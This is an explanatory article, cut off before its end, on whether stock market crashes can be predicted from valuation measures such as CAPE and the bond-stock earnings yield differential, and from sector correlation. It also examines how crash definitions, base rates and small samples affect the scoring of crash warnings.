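# Predicting Stock Market Crashes from Valuation and Correlation: The Evidence and the Problem of Few Crashes

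## What a crash warning claims and what it is based on

A stock market crash is a large, fast fall in share prices across a whole market. Forecasters who warn of one usually do so because shares have become expensive relative to company profits, or because parts of the market that normally move separately have started to rise and fall together. Economists have argued for decades about whether such warnings work. The question is hard to settle because big crashes are rare. People who argue about a warning also often disagree, without noticing, about what the forecaster claimed.

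### December 1996

On 3 December 1996 Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, spoke to the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. According to the finance magazine CFO, he told them that share prices were unreasonably high and that, judging by history, shares would be a poor investment over the next ten years. Two days later the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, asked in his speech *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1996), "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values"? Greenspan did not answer the question, but traders sold shares. *Irrational Exuberance* (Shiller, 2005) lists falls of 3.2% in Tokyo and 4% in Germany. The US market largely recovered within the day, and prices then doubled.

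A claim that "prices doubled" relies on a stock index, an average of many share prices used to represent the market. The S&P 500 covers 500 large US companies and gives the bigger ones more weight, the Dow covers only 30 companies, and the Nasdaq leans towards technology. The S&P 500 closed at 744 on the day of Greenspan's speech. It gained 31% in 1997, 26% in 1998 and 20% in 1999, a compound gain of 98%. With dividends included, the Wilshire 5000, an index of nearly every US share, rose 114% between the speech and the peak of March 2000, according to *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18* (Elfenbein, 2014).

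Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, puts the S&P 500's peak at 1,527.46 on 24 March 2000 and its low at 776.76 on 9 October 2002. The drawdown, which is the percentage fall from the latest peak, was (1,527.46 − 776.76) / 1,527.46, or 49.1%. Even at that low, the index was about 4% above its level on the day of the speech. It did not fall lower until the next crash, when it reached 676.53 in March 2009.

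People who ignored the warning did worse in the Nasdaq. According to R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now*, the inflation-adjusted index had tripled by the end of 1999, but it was back at its December 1996 level by September 2001 and 21% below it in February 2009.

Whether Shiller was right depends on which claim is meant. One claim is that prices are high compared with profits or with the past, which anyone with the data can check the same day. Another is that returns over the next ten years or so will be low. The third, which is what most people hear in a warning, is that a crash of a given size will come by a given date.

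Low long-run returns and crashes can each occur without the other. Suppose an index trades at 30 times earnings, and over ten years earnings grow by 4% a year while the multiple drifts down to 20. Earnings end up 48% higher and the multiple a third lower, so the price ends about 1% below where it started, which can happen without a crash. The S&P 500 did crash in 1987, falling 33.5% between August and December, yet someone who bought at the August peak had four and a half times their money by March 2000, before dividends.

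Shiller had claimed that prices were high and that ten-year returns would be low, but he had not named a date for a crash. He wrote in the 2005 book, "I cannot accurately predict the ups and downs of the markets." When an interviewer mentioned people who had called a bubble, Eugene Fama, the University of Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Shiller, replied that Shiller "was saying that since 1996". WESA's *Economics Nobel Nobody Knows What Stocks Are Going to Do Today* (2013) reprints the exchange. Fama's objection is strong against someone who forecasts crash dates but weaker against a ten-year forecast.

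The ten-year forecast is also hard to score, because the result depends on the end date. The ten years ended in December 2006, during a rise that took the S&P 500 to 1,565 the following October. At that peak, the index had gained about 7% a year since the warning, before dividends. That is hard to call poor, so the forecast looked wrong in its eleventh year. By March 2009, in the thirteenth year, the index was 9% below its level at the time of the warning, and the forecast looked right.

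### Why high prices might matter

A company's earnings are its profits, usually stated per share and per year. The P/E ratio is the share price divided by those earnings, so a $60 share with $3 of earnings has a P/E of 20. The earnings yield is the inverse, here 5%. A share price can rise because the company earns more or because buyers pay more for each dollar of earnings, and the P/E ratio separates the two. In the late 1990s, prices rose mostly because buyers paid more for each dollar of earnings. By Shiller's figures, the Dow more than tripled between early 1994 and January 2000, while US corporate profits rose less than 60%.

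Why should a high P/E be dangerous? Start with what a share is for. Its owner receives dividends, the part of earnings that the company pays out. If dividends grow at a yearly rate g for ever and investors want a yearly return r, the share is worth next year's dividend divided by (r − g). For a company that pays out half its earnings, the P/E that these expectations justify is

P/E = 0.5 × (1 + g) / (r − g)

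*Is the Stock Market "Overvalued"?*, a Princeton article from February 1997, gives an example with a required return (r) of 8%. If investors expect growth (g) of 6%, the justified P/E is 26.5. If they expect 5%, it drops to 17.5, a fall of 34%. For a cheaper share, with expected growth of 3% and a P/E of 10.3, the same one-point cut lowers the P/E to 8.5, a fall of 17%. When r and g are close together, a small change in either moves the price a lot. This is what people mean when they say that high prices have further to fall.

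The formula gives the size of the fall if investors change their minds, but not when or whether they will. A high P/E also need not be a mistake. San Francisco Fed's *Bubbles Tomorrow and Bubbles Yesterday, but Never Bubbles Today?* gives two ordinary reasons for high prices. Investors may expect dividends to grow faster, or they may have become content with a lower return. In the second case, buyers accepted the poor returns when they paid the price. So a high P/E points much more directly to low long-run returns than to a crash next year.

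The valuation indicators in use today go back to the late 1980s. One line of them comes from Shiller and the economist John Campbell, who compared prices with earnings averaged over many years. A single year's earnings can mislead because profits collapse in recessions, which can push the P/E up sharply just when shares are cheap. Their work led to the cyclically adjusted P/E, or CAPE, which uses a ten-year average of inflation-adjusted earnings.

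The other line began in Japan. In 1988 Yamaichi Securities, then the country's fourth-largest securities firm, brought over William Ziemba, a finance professor from the University of British Columbia, who asked to run a study group on crashes with some of the firm's young researchers. Lleo and Ziemba (2014), in *Some Historical Perspectives on the Bond-Stock Yield Model for Crash Prediction*, retell how it went. Ziemba reasoned that shares and bonds compete for the same money. When a safe government bond pays a lot, fewer people want shares, and a P/E that looked fine at low interest rates no longer does. The measure is a single subtraction, the bond-stock earnings yield differential or BSEYD:

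BSEYD = government bond yield − earnings yield of shares

In January 1987 US 30-year bonds yielded 7.47% and the S&P 500's earnings yield was 6.49%, a gap of 0.98 points. By September the bond yield was 9.66% and the earnings yield 5.52%, a gap of 4.14 points. The market crashed in October. Ziemba treated a gap far above its past range as a danger signal, and counted a 10% fall in the index within one year as a crash.

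This episode also gave Ziemba the idea, so it illustrates the measure without testing it. Critics also object to the measure's logic. Inflation raises bond yields, but over time it also raises the money value of company earnings, so the subtraction compares a nominal quantity with something closer to a real one. Lleo and Ziemba accept the point but call it a minor flaw, and care more about whether the signal works.

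### Why sectors that move together might matter

A sector is a group of companies in the same line of business, such as banks, energy or technology. Correlation measures how closely two series of returns move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they move in lockstep, at 0 they have no tendency to move together or in opposite directions, and at −1 they always move in opposite directions.

Spreading money across sectors protects an investor only if the sectors don't all move together. Suppose an investor puts equal sums in ten sectors, each with a standard deviation of 20% in yearly returns. If every pair of sectors has the same correlation c, the portfolio's standard deviation is 20% × √(0.1 + 0.9c). This is 10.6% when c is 0.2, but 18.1% when c is 0.8, only slightly below the 20% for a single sector.

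That is arithmetic, and it applies equally to gains and losses. A crash warning also requires the claim that a shock to one part of a tightly linked market spreads to the rest. Forced selling is one way this could happen. For example, an investor who has borrowed to buy bank shares and loses money on them may have to sell energy shares to repay the loan.

Mark Kritzman, an investment manager who also teaches at MIT, made this claim with Yuanzhen Li, Sebastien Page and Roberto Rigobon after the 2008 financial crisis. Their indicator is the absorption ratio, the share of the total movement in a set of returns that a few common factors explain. In *Systemic risk measurement an early warning for investors*, an article on a news site for large investors, Kritzman describes a market with a high ratio as fragile because bad shocks travel through it faster and further.

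A warning that the market is fragile predicts a fall only if a shock comes. Kritzman gives an example from 2011, when the measure moved from resilient to fragile but the news was good and the market did not sell off. That may just be how fragility works, but it lets a forecaster excuse any false alarm by saying that the shock never came. The only protection is to state beforehand how often a crash should follow a warning.

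### Dates and probabilities

Anyone who predicts a crash without giving a date will be right eventually, because the chance of a crash rises with the length of the period. Suppose, for simplicity, that a crash of some stated size starts in one year out of ten on average, and that each year is independent of the others. Then a blind guess that a crash will start in the coming year has a 10% chance of being right, which is the base rate. Over five years the base rate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and over ten years it is 65%.

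A crash warning for a given period can be a yes-or-no call or a probability. For a yes-or-no call, the forecaster sets a threshold and predicts a crash within, say, a year when the indicator crosses it. The signal is a hit if the crash comes in that time and a false alarm if it doesn't. If the forecaster instead gives a 30% probability, a year without a crash does not refute the forecast, since the forecaster expected that outcome seven times in ten. Checking it requires collecting many such forecasts and seeing whether crashes followed about three in ten of them.

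The probability is usually the more justified of the two, and it can be useful even when a crash is unlikely. A pension fund that learns the risk of a crash has risen from 10% to 30% might want to hold fewer shares.

### Fama's challenge

Fama objects to more than bad timing. His Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" (quoted in Greenwood, Shleifer and You, *Bubbles for Fama*, 2018). The key word is "predictable". In a 2016 discussion filmed by Chicago Booth Review, Fama asked for a systematic way to identify bubbles that included a prediction that they would end, and he attributed most of the bubbles people talk about to "20/20 hindsight".

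The theory behind this is market efficiency, the idea that prices already reflect what people know. If investors knew shares were going to fall, they would sell today, and the price would drop now instead of later. CIO's *You Can't Spot a Bubble, So Don't Even Try, Says Eugene Fama* reports Fama's story about a group of Stanford professors who picked out bubbles in charts of supposed farm prices that were actually random numbers.

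In the same 2016 discussion, Fama also said that the market went up after the warning of irrational exuberance and "never goes back to that point". The S&P 500 stayed above its level at the time of the warning through the low of 2002 but fell below it in 2009. By 2001 the Nasdaq, adjusted for inflation, had already fallen below its own level at the time of the warning. This error does not undermine his logical challenge.

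Greenwood and colleagues point out that this argument conflates the average return with the chance of a crash. Suppose a normal year has a 10% chance of a 40% loss and a 90% chance of a 10% gain, while a year in an overheated market has a 40% chance of the same loss and a 60% chance of a 35% gain. The average return is 5% in both years, but a crash is four times as likely in the overheated year. Investors who care only about the average return have no reason to sell, so efficient trading need not remove the extra crash risk. A crash warning could therefore be informative even if Fama is right about average returns.

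Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, makes a different objection, that a bubble can exist without a predictable end. In the theory of "rational bubbles", a share's price is its proper value plus an extra part that people pay for only because they expect to sell it on. If investors want 8% a year and the extra part has a 10% chance of vanishing in any given year, it has to grow by 20% in the years it survives, since 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. Everybody can know that the bubble exists, and the average return is still 8%, but no one can predict the year it will end. In this model, the eventual fall gets bigger as the bubble grows but its yearly probability stays the same, so a valuation ratio can't be used to predict when the fall will come.

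Richard Thaler, Fama's colleague and opponent in the 2016 discussion, preferred to define a bubble by price alone, as a price above any rational valuation. Fama asked how that could be tested. Thaler's best case was an investment fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which owned nothing in Cuba. The fund had long traded at 10 to 15% below the value of its holdings. When President Obama announced warmer relations with Cuba, it jumped to 70% above, though the value of its holdings had not changed. The example works only because anyone could add up what the fund owned. Thaler conceded that in something like the housing market, people can only suspect a bubble. The same is true of the stock market as a whole, because its proper value depends on decades of future profits.

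The remaining evidence for a crash warning is the forecaster's record of past predictions. In WNIN's *What's a Bubble* (2013), Fama complains that after each crash the media find somebody who predicted it, but nobody checks that person's earlier predictions to see whether it was luck. Fama would be convinced if Shiller called the next ten bubbles. Shiller thought he could probably do this if he lived long enough. Yardeni Research lists only nine falls of 20% or more in the S&P 500 between 1966 and 2022, so the test would take decades.

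## Deciding what counts as a crash

Yardeni Research's count of nine falls since 1966 depends on its 20% threshold. A 19% threshold would raise the count to at least fourteen, because five more falls in the S&P 500 stopped between 19% and 20%: those of 1976-78, 1990, 1998, 2011 and 2018. An investor would hardly notice the difference between losing 19.9%, as in 1990, and losing 20%, but a forecaster who had warned of the 1990 fall would be right under the 19% threshold and wrong under the 20% one. Scoring a warning therefore requires a definition of a crash, which involves more decisions than it seems to.

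### How far and how fast

Traders and journalists call a fall of at least 10% from a recent high a correction, and a fall of at least 20% a bear market. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling' as the AI selloff drags the S&P* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade as saying that only five of the 15 corrections from record highs since 1983 became bear markets. By that count, a forecaster who defines a crash as a 20% fall has about a third as many cases to learn from as one who uses 10%.

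*Is The 10% Correction Level an Arbitrary Point for Stocks?* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2026) looks at 24 corrections in the S&P 500 since 1950. Over the following year the index gained 5.7% on average, against 9.3% in a typical year, and the article suggests that alarming headlines may set off more selling. That is possible, but the article doesn't compare these corrections with falls of 9% or 11%, so it can't show that the 10% line itself matters.

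Researchers choose how large a fall counts as a crash to suit their questions. In *Does the Bond-Stock Earning Yield Differential Model Predict Equity Market Corrections*, Lleo and Ziemba (2014) follow Ziemba's rule and count a 10% fall in the S&P 500 within a year (252 trading days) as a crash. They find 18 crashes between 1962 and 2012, of which 13 reached 15%, 11 reached 19%, seven reached 20% and four reached 30%.

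In *U.S. Stock Market Crashes and Their Aftermath*, Mishkin and White (2002) based their threshold on October 1929, when the Dow fell 12.8% and 11.7% on consecutive days, and October 1987, when it fell 22.6% in one day. Both falls were slightly over 20%, so they set the threshold at 20%. They then searched for falls of that size over one day, five days, one month, three months and one year, and found 15 US crashes in the twentieth century.

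They applied the rule with some judgement. The Nasdaq fell by more than 20% in 1982 and 1984, but they left out both falls because prices recovered fairly quickly and Wall Street did not remember them as crashes. They also left out 1914, when the stock market closed for more than four months. These are sensible decisions, but a catalogue that relies on reputation will favour well-remembered crashes, which are also the ones people have in mind when they design an indicator.

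The time window matters as much as the size of the fall. The S&P 500 fell 27.1% between November 1980 and August 1982, but this is not among Mishkin and White's 15 crashes, probably because it took 622 days and their longest window was a year. Lleo and Ziemba count it because the index fell its first 10% within a year.

Greenwood and colleagues, who study industries whose prices have already shot up, use a larger fall and a longer window. They define a crash as a drawdown of at least 40% within two years of spotting the price rise. They chose two years so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996 and claim that a crash in 2000 proved them right. This definition misses slow declines. An industry that lost 20% a year for the next four years would fall 59% in total, but it would not count as a crash because it would fall only 36% in the first two years.

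### Which prices

An index's lowest point during a day is usually below its close, so intraday prices make a fall look deeper than closing prices do. Monthly data make it look shallower because they smooth over the worst days. Lleo and Ziemba's daily closes give a fall of 33.5% in 1987 and 19.9% in 1990, while Mishkin and White's monthly figures give 26.8% and 14.7%. Mishkin and White count 1990 as a crash only because the Nasdaq fell 28.0%.

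Adjusting for inflation can also change whether a fall counts as a crash. The S&P 500 fell 19.4% between September 1976 and March 1978, just short of the usual 20% threshold for a bear market. But US consumer prices rose roughly 10% over those eighteen months, so the real fall was 1 − 0.806/1.10, or about 27%. If dividends paid 4% a year, they reduced the investor's real loss to about 22%.

Barro and Ursúa (2009), in *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, count a crash when investors lose at least 25% after inflation over a period that can last several years. They study how often crashes and economic depressions occur together, so a slow loss matters to them as much as a quick one. They find 232 crashes in 30 countries up to 2006, nearly eight per country.

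The choice of index can change the answer even more. In Mishkin and White's monthly data, the S&P 500 had fallen 22.9% from its 2000 peak by December 2001, and the Nasdaq 50.7%. A researcher studying a single industry also has to decide whether to measure its fall in absolute terms or relative to the market. An industry that falls 40% while the market falls 45% has crashed in absolute terms, the measure Greenwood and colleagues use, but it has beaten the market.

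The size of a fall also depends on which high it is measured from. Schaeffer's measures from the all-time high, while LPL Financial's *S&P 500 Teetering on the Edge of a Bear Market* uses the highest price of the past 52 weeks. The choice matters little in most years but a great deal after 1929, because the Dow did not get back to its April 1930 level until 1952. Someone who measures only from record highs would therefore merge five of Mishkin and White's crashes (1929, 1930-33, 1937, 1940 and 1946) into one.

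### The definitions side by side

William Goetzmann, a finance professor at Yale, has used two further definitions. In a 2015 paper on stock markets around the world, he counted a fall of half as a crash. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) defines a crash as a boom followed by the loss of the entire earlier gain, so the fall required depends on the size of the boom. To wipe out a gain of g, prices must fall by g / (1 + g), which is 33% after a 50% gain, 43% after a 75% gain and 50% after a doubling. If prices rise further before they turn, the fall from the peak must be larger.

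Both definitions are strict enough to narrowly exclude one of the best-known crashes in history, at least when measured on the S&P 500 from the day of Greenspan's speech. The index rose 105% between the speech and its peak in March 2000, then fell 49.1%. It would have had to fall 50% to count as a halving and 51.3% to count as a full reversal.

| Study | Fall that counts | Time allowed | Prices | Number found |
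|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lleo and Ziemba | 10% | One year | S&P 500, daily closes | 18 in the US, 1962-2012 |
| Mishkin and White | 20% | One day to one year | Dow, S&P 500 and Nasdaq, mostly monthly and nominal | 15 in the US, twentieth century |
| Barro and Ursúa | 25% | Several years | National markets, inflation-adjusted returns | 232 in 30 countries, up to 2006 |
| Greenwood and colleagues | 40% | Two years after spotting a run-up | US industries, monthly returns | 21 after 40 run-ups, 1928-2012 |
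| Goetzmann's halving rule, as applied by Goetzmann and colleagues | 50% | One year | US market, monthly prices without dividends | 9 overlapping one-year periods, 1792-2024 |
| Goetzmann and colleagues | Full reversal of a boom | One, three or five years | US market, monthly prices without dividends | 10 reversals within five years, from 65 overlapping periods in which prices had doubled over three years |

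The numbers in the final column are not directly comparable, because one historical crash can fall inside many overlapping periods. None of these definitions is the single correct one. A pension fund that must sell shares to pay pensions may care about a 10% fall within a year, while an economist studying depressions may not. But quoting the success rate of warnings of a 10% fall can mislead people who think of a crash as something like 1929.

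### Two near misses

The S&P 500 has come within about a percentage point of a well-known threshold twice in the past two years. In 2025 it fell after President Trump announced steep tariffs. *S&P 500 on pace to confirm bear market* (Chauhan and Singh, 2025) gives its record close in February, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) gives its close on 8 April. In early 2026 it fell as oil prices climbed during the war with Iran. *It's like we fell down an escalator that's going up* (Ro, 2026) gives the closing prices for that fall.

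| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record close | 6,144.15 (19 February) | 6,978.60 (27 January) |
| Lowest close | 4,982.77 (8 April) | 6,343.72 (30 March) |
| Drawdown | 18.9% | 9.1% |
| Threshold | 20%, or 4,915.32 | 10%, or 6,280.74 |
| Further fall needed from the low | 1.4% | 1.0% |

The index fell 1.57% on 8 April 2025. One more day like it would have produced a bear market.

Suppose a forecaster had warned on 19 February 2025 that the S&P 500 would fall by at least 20% within three months. The warning would have been wrong, because the largest fall on closing prices was 18.9%. A warning of at least 18% would have been right, and a warning of at least 19% would have been right only if the fall was rounded to the nearest whole number. Likewise, a warning on 27 January 2026 of a fall of at least 10% within three months would have been wrong, but a warning of at least 9% would have been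 right.

In both years, using different prices would have changed whether the fall met the same threshold. Jay Woods, a strategist at Freedom Capital Markets, put the 2025 fall at 21% on intraday prices. Based on the closing levels in Fidelity's *US STOCKS-Trump tariff tailspin worsens, Nasdaq confirms in bear market*, the Nasdaq was already 22.7% below its record on 4 April, while the Dow was 14.9% below its own. In March 2026 the Dow, the Nasdaq and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, all closed at least 10% below their records, as Schaeffer's reported, but the S&P 500 did not.

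A longer window also makes the 2026 warning correct. The S&P 500 recovered and set a new record on 6 October, then closed more than 10% below that record on 20 November, Lichtenberg reported. A January warning of a 10% fall within a year therefore came true in the tenth month. By then, however, the index was only about 1% below its January high, so someone who had sold in January and stayed out would have missed a rise and a fall that nearly cancelled out.

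The choice of index can matter even when everyone is honest. A forecaster who believes in an indicator will naturally remember that the Nasdaq crashed, while a sceptic will remember that the S&P 500 did not, and both can cite accurate figures.

### Putting a date on the crash

A fall can last for years, so a researcher has to date the crash to a single day, which could be the peak, the trough, or the day when the fall first reaches the threshold. Investors can recognise a peak or a trough only afterwards, and even then people disagree. For example, Lleo and Ziemba end the crash that began in March 2000 at 21 September 2001, with the index down 36.8%, while Yardeni Research follows the same fall to October 2002 and measures a fall of 49.1%.

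The threshold date avoids this problem because it is known as soon as the index closes 10% below its high. Lleo and Ziemba use this date and count a signal as correct if the index reaches the threshold within 504 trading days, about two years.

The market can take many months to fall 10% from its peak, so a signal can arrive when prices are already falling and still count as a prediction. Under Lleo and Ziemba's rules, the signal can come up to 251 trading days after the peak, as long as it comes at least one day before the fall reaches 10%.

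Suppose an index peaks at 100 and slides to 91. The indicator then gives a signal, and the next day the index closes at 90. The forecaster gets credit for predicting a 10% crash, but an investor who sold on the signal avoided a loss of only 1.1%. The prediction was also easy, because an index already down 9% is much more likely to be down 10% soon than an index at its peak, whether or not the indicator contains any information. A late signal shows skill only if crashes follow it more often than they follow declines of that size in general.

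The S&P 500 peaked on 29 November 1968 and reached a 10% decline on 20 June 1969. Before the index reached that decline, one version of the BSEYD gave signals in June 1967, in May 1968, on 18 November 1968 and in late May 1969. If Lleo and Ziemba had dated the crash at the peak, the last signal would have been almost six months too late, while the one on 18 November would have counted because it came eleven days before the peak.

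The late signal was still useful, because the index fell another 29% from the 10% line before reaching its low in May 1970. For the 1999 crash, however, Lleo and Ziemba's table gives 18 October as both the date the S&P 500 reached the 10% line and the date of the trough, so someone who sold that day sold at the bottom.

Dating crashes at the trough would be even more generous to the indicator. A signal in early May 1970, when the market had already lost much of its value, could then count as a prediction of the crash. Greenwood and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the full 40% drawdown to begin after they have spotted the price rise.

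### Writing the definition down first

Researchers should define a crash before looking at any indicator. The definition should specify the size of the fall, the time window, the index and the price series, including whether prices are daily or monthly, closing or intraday, and nominal or adjusted for inflation. For example: "Within 12 months of the signal, the S&P 500 closes at least 20% below its highest close since the signal, in nominal terms and without dividends." Two people who disagree about an indicator could use this definition and still score its predictions the same way.

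This stops the forecaster from moving the threshold afterwards, but the threshold is still arbitrary. The forecaster should therefore also report results for neighbouring thresholds, such as 15%, 18%, 19%, 21% and 25%. On Lleo and Ziemba's list, lowering the threshold from 20% to 19% raises the number of crashes from 7 to 11, which is enough to change any success rate a good deal. Greenwood and colleagues say that other ways of identifying a crash sorted their run-ups in much the same way.

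A forecaster can give a probability for each of several thresholds, for example a 40% chance of a fall of at least 10%, a 22% chance of at least 15% and a 12% chance of at least 20%. A fall of 18.9% then counts as a crash for the first two probabilities but not for the third, so the forecaster's score no longer depends on the choice of a single threshold.

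## Counting the crashes and working out what they can prove

After defining a crash, a forecaster has to count the past ones. The count gives the base rate that a warning has to beat, and it limits how much anyone can learn from the warning's record. The arithmetic is short, and most mistakes happen before it, because the usual way of searching a price history counts one crash as many.

### 232 years of US prices

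Goetzmann and colleagues used a monthly price index of 100 large US companies from 1792 to 2024. They looked for months when the index was far above its level one or three years earlier, then checked what followed. A further boom is another rise of the same size, and a full reversal is a fall that erases the whole gain.

| Rise up to that month | Months that qualify | Further boom within five years | Full reversal within five years |
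|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in three years | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% in three years | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| 100% in three years | 65 | 7 | 10 |
| 25% in one year | 315 | 161 | 37 |
| 50% in one year | 43 | 18 | 8 |

After three-year rises of 50%, further booms outnumber full reversals by almost three to one. After 75% rises the two are equally common, and after a doubling, reversals outnumber further booms 10 to 7. Their conclusion that a further boom is more likely than a full reversal after a boom of any size holds only for the 50% rises.

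Goetzmann and colleagues' counts of falls "within" one or five years seem to record where the index stood at the end of each period. Of the 47 months that ended a one-year fall of 30% or more, they count 13 with a further 30% fall within one year but only 6 within five years. The five-year count could not be smaller if it included falls at any point in the period. A market that lost its whole gain by the second year and regained it by the fifth would then be missing from the 50 reversals.

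Even the three-to-one ratio is a poor test of crash warnings, because share prices tend to rise over time, so a gain of half over five years is more common than a loss of a third, with or without a boom. A better test compares the risk of a large fall after a boom with the risk at other times, and the same counts allow a rough version. Of the 394 cases of a 50% boom, 23 (5.8%) had fully reversed one year later, a fall of at least 33%. Over the whole history, the index fell by 30% or more in 47 of roughly 2,700 twelve-month periods (1.7%). Large falls were more than three times as common after a boom.

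The 23 cases are months, and two market peaks with a dozen bad starting months each could produce all of them, so they support crash warnings less than they first appear to.

### One boom counted many times

Suppose an index rises 2% a month for four years, then quickly drops back to where it started and stays there. The index gains 104% in the first 36 months, so the three-year period ending in month 36 counts as a doubling. So does the period ending in month 37, which shares 35 of its 36 months with the one before. By the peak in month 48, this one boom has produced 13 doublings. The one crash that follows produces 13 full reversals, because the index ends at or below the level where each of those periods began.

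Goetzmann and colleagues warn that the 7 further doublings and 10 reversals "may reflect one or two episodes", and that precise odds calculated from such counts "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence". Yale Alumni Magazine's *Nowhere to go but up?* (2026) nevertheless reports the same ten overlapping reversals as ten bubble episodes in more than two centuries.

*Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) lists stock markets that doubled over three years, using calendar-year returns after inflation from 1900 to 2014. Three of the cases are in the US, ending in 1928, 1935 and 1997. Investors who bought at the end of 1928 had lost 60% after three years and were still down 36% after five. Those who bought at the end of 1935 were up 4% after five years, and those who bought at the end of 1997 were down 15%. The list misses doublings that ran from June to June, for example, and leaves out the nineteenth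 century. The 65 months may therefore come from more than three booms, but probably not from more than a handful.

Checking an indicator every month adds only a little information when the indicator changes slowly, as valuation ratios do. Fifty years of data contain ten separate five-year periods, and sampling them monthly gives about as much information as twelve would.

### From a count to a base rate

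If crashes of a stated size come at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one within h years is

P = 1 − exp(−λh)

To see why, we can cut the horizon into n short slices. The chance of a crash in each slice is about λh/n, so the chance of no crash in any of them is (1 − λh/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λh) as the slices get shorter. With one crash a decade and a horizon of two years, λh is 0.2 and the base rate, 1 − exp(−λh), is 18%. Treating each year as a separate one-in-ten draw gives 19%, which is slightly higher because a rate of one a decade allows for two crashes in the same year.

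| Crashes counted | Rate per year | Within six months | Within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a decade (example) | 0.10 | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Falls of 20%: 15 in 100 years (Mishkin and White) | 0.15 | 7% | 14% | 26% |
| Falls of 10%: 18 in 51 years (Lleo and Ziemba) | 0.35 | 16% | 30% | 51% |

Lleo and Ziemba allow two years for a crash to follow a BSEYD signal. A forecaster who picked dates at random would be right half the time over the same window, so the BSEYD's record should be compared with that rate.

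The base rate is estimated from only fifteen crashes in a century. The 95% interval for the true rate is 0.084 to 0.247 crashes a year, which gives a two-year base rate of 15% to 39%.

The formula also assumes that a crash is equally likely at every moment and that one crash does not change the chance of the next. Real crashes cluster. For example, five of Mishkin and White's fifteen came between 1929 and 1946. In the 2026 count, 13 of the 47 months that ended a one-year fall of 30% were followed by another such fall over the next year. That is 28%, compared with 1.7% of all twelve-month periods, though those 13 cases also overlap and may all belong to one slump.

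Bunching lowers the base rate for a window that starts on a random date. If ten crashes in a century came as five close pairs, a two-year window would contain a crash only about 10% of the time instead of 18%, although the average would still be one crash a decade. Just after a crash, the risk would be much higher than the formula gives.

### What investors think the risk is

Since 1989, Robert Shiller has asked wealthy individual investors and institutions how likely they think a "catastrophic stock market crash" is in the next six months, like that of 28 October 1929 or 19 October 1987. The Dow fell by more than a tenth on each of those days.

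Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2024), in *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, analysed 16,214 answers, which averaged 19.3%. The standard deviation was 19.8 percentage points, and a minority of very high answers pulled the average up. Kim (2016), in *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys*, gives a median of 10% for 1989 to 2015.

Two such days in the 59 years from late October 1929 to the end of 1988 give an estimated rate of 0.034 a year, or 1.7% over six months. This is an overestimate, because the period begins just before the first crash and ends soon after the second. Over the whole history of the Dow, the six-month figure is about 1%.

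Two crashes are very few, but they are enough to show that the median answer is too high. The 95% interval for the six-month risk runs from 0.2% to 5.9%, and even its upper end is well below the median answer.

Option prices also suggest that the survey answers are too high. Some options pay out if the index drops below a set level, and their prices imply a probability of such a drop. In *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, the average implied probability of a fall of at least 15% over six months is 6.2%. That should be an upper limit on the probability of a one-day crash of that size, yet the survey answers were about 13 percentage points higher.

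Some of the gap may come from how respondents defined a crash, because the survey question gives two dates but doesn't include the words "in one day". A respondent thinking of any 20% fall should have answered about 7%, based on the Mishkin and White rate, and one thinking of a 10% fall about 16%. On those readings, the median answer of 10% looks sensible, and the mean is too high by much less than a factor of ten.

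In July 2016, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller tested the wording by giving 500 people recruited online one of four versions of the question. One version dropped "catastrophic" and said "decline" instead of "crash", another replaced the two dates with "of 20%", and another left out the clause about crashes spreading from abroad. The answers differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and no difference was statistically significant. But no version specified a single day, so the experiment doesn't rule out the looser reading.

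Respondents' answers varied with things that have no bearing on shares. People who had recently had a moderate earthquake within about 30 miles gave higher crash probabilities. Kim also reports that after market falls, gloomy newspaper articles were associated with higher estimates, while cheerful articles had no effect. Forecasters read the same newspapers, so they have good reason to start from a count of past crashes and adjust it.

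### Three hits out of three

Suppose an indicator has given three signals and a crash followed each within the horizon, for an observed hit rate of 100%. If its true hit rate is p, the chance of three hits in three signals is p³, which is 2.5% when p is 29% and smaller when p is lower. The exact 95% interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end, therefore runs from 29% to 100%.

The interval narrows slowly as the record gets longer. It runs from 28% to 99% for four hits out of five, from 44% to 97% for eight out of ten, and from 56% to 94% for sixteen out of twenty.

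Whether three out of three is impressive depends on the base rate. For 10% falls within two years the base rate is 51%, so three dates chosen at random would all be hits 13% of the time. It would take six hits in a row to push the bottom of the interval above 51%. For a crash that comes once a decade, three random dates would all be hits only 0.6% of the time. A perfect record would then be real evidence of skill, provided the forecaster fixed the indicator in advance, did not pick it from many candidates, and the hits came before three separate crashes. Several signals before the same crash, like the BSEYD's before June 1969, are closer to one case than to several.

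The same calculation shows how much uncertainty overlapping months can add. If the 65 months were independent cases, ten reversals would put the true reversal rate between about 8% and 27%. If they came from only three booms, one of which ended in a full reversal, the interval would run from 1% to 91%.

### How long a fair test takes

Suppose the risk of a crash is 5% in an ordinary year, and a forecaster says it rises to 15% when an indicator is above its threshold. The obvious test is to count the crashes in those years. The test can show skill where there is none or miss skill that is there. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of the first mistake and a 20% chance of the second (80% power).

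NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula for the number of cases, N:

N = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

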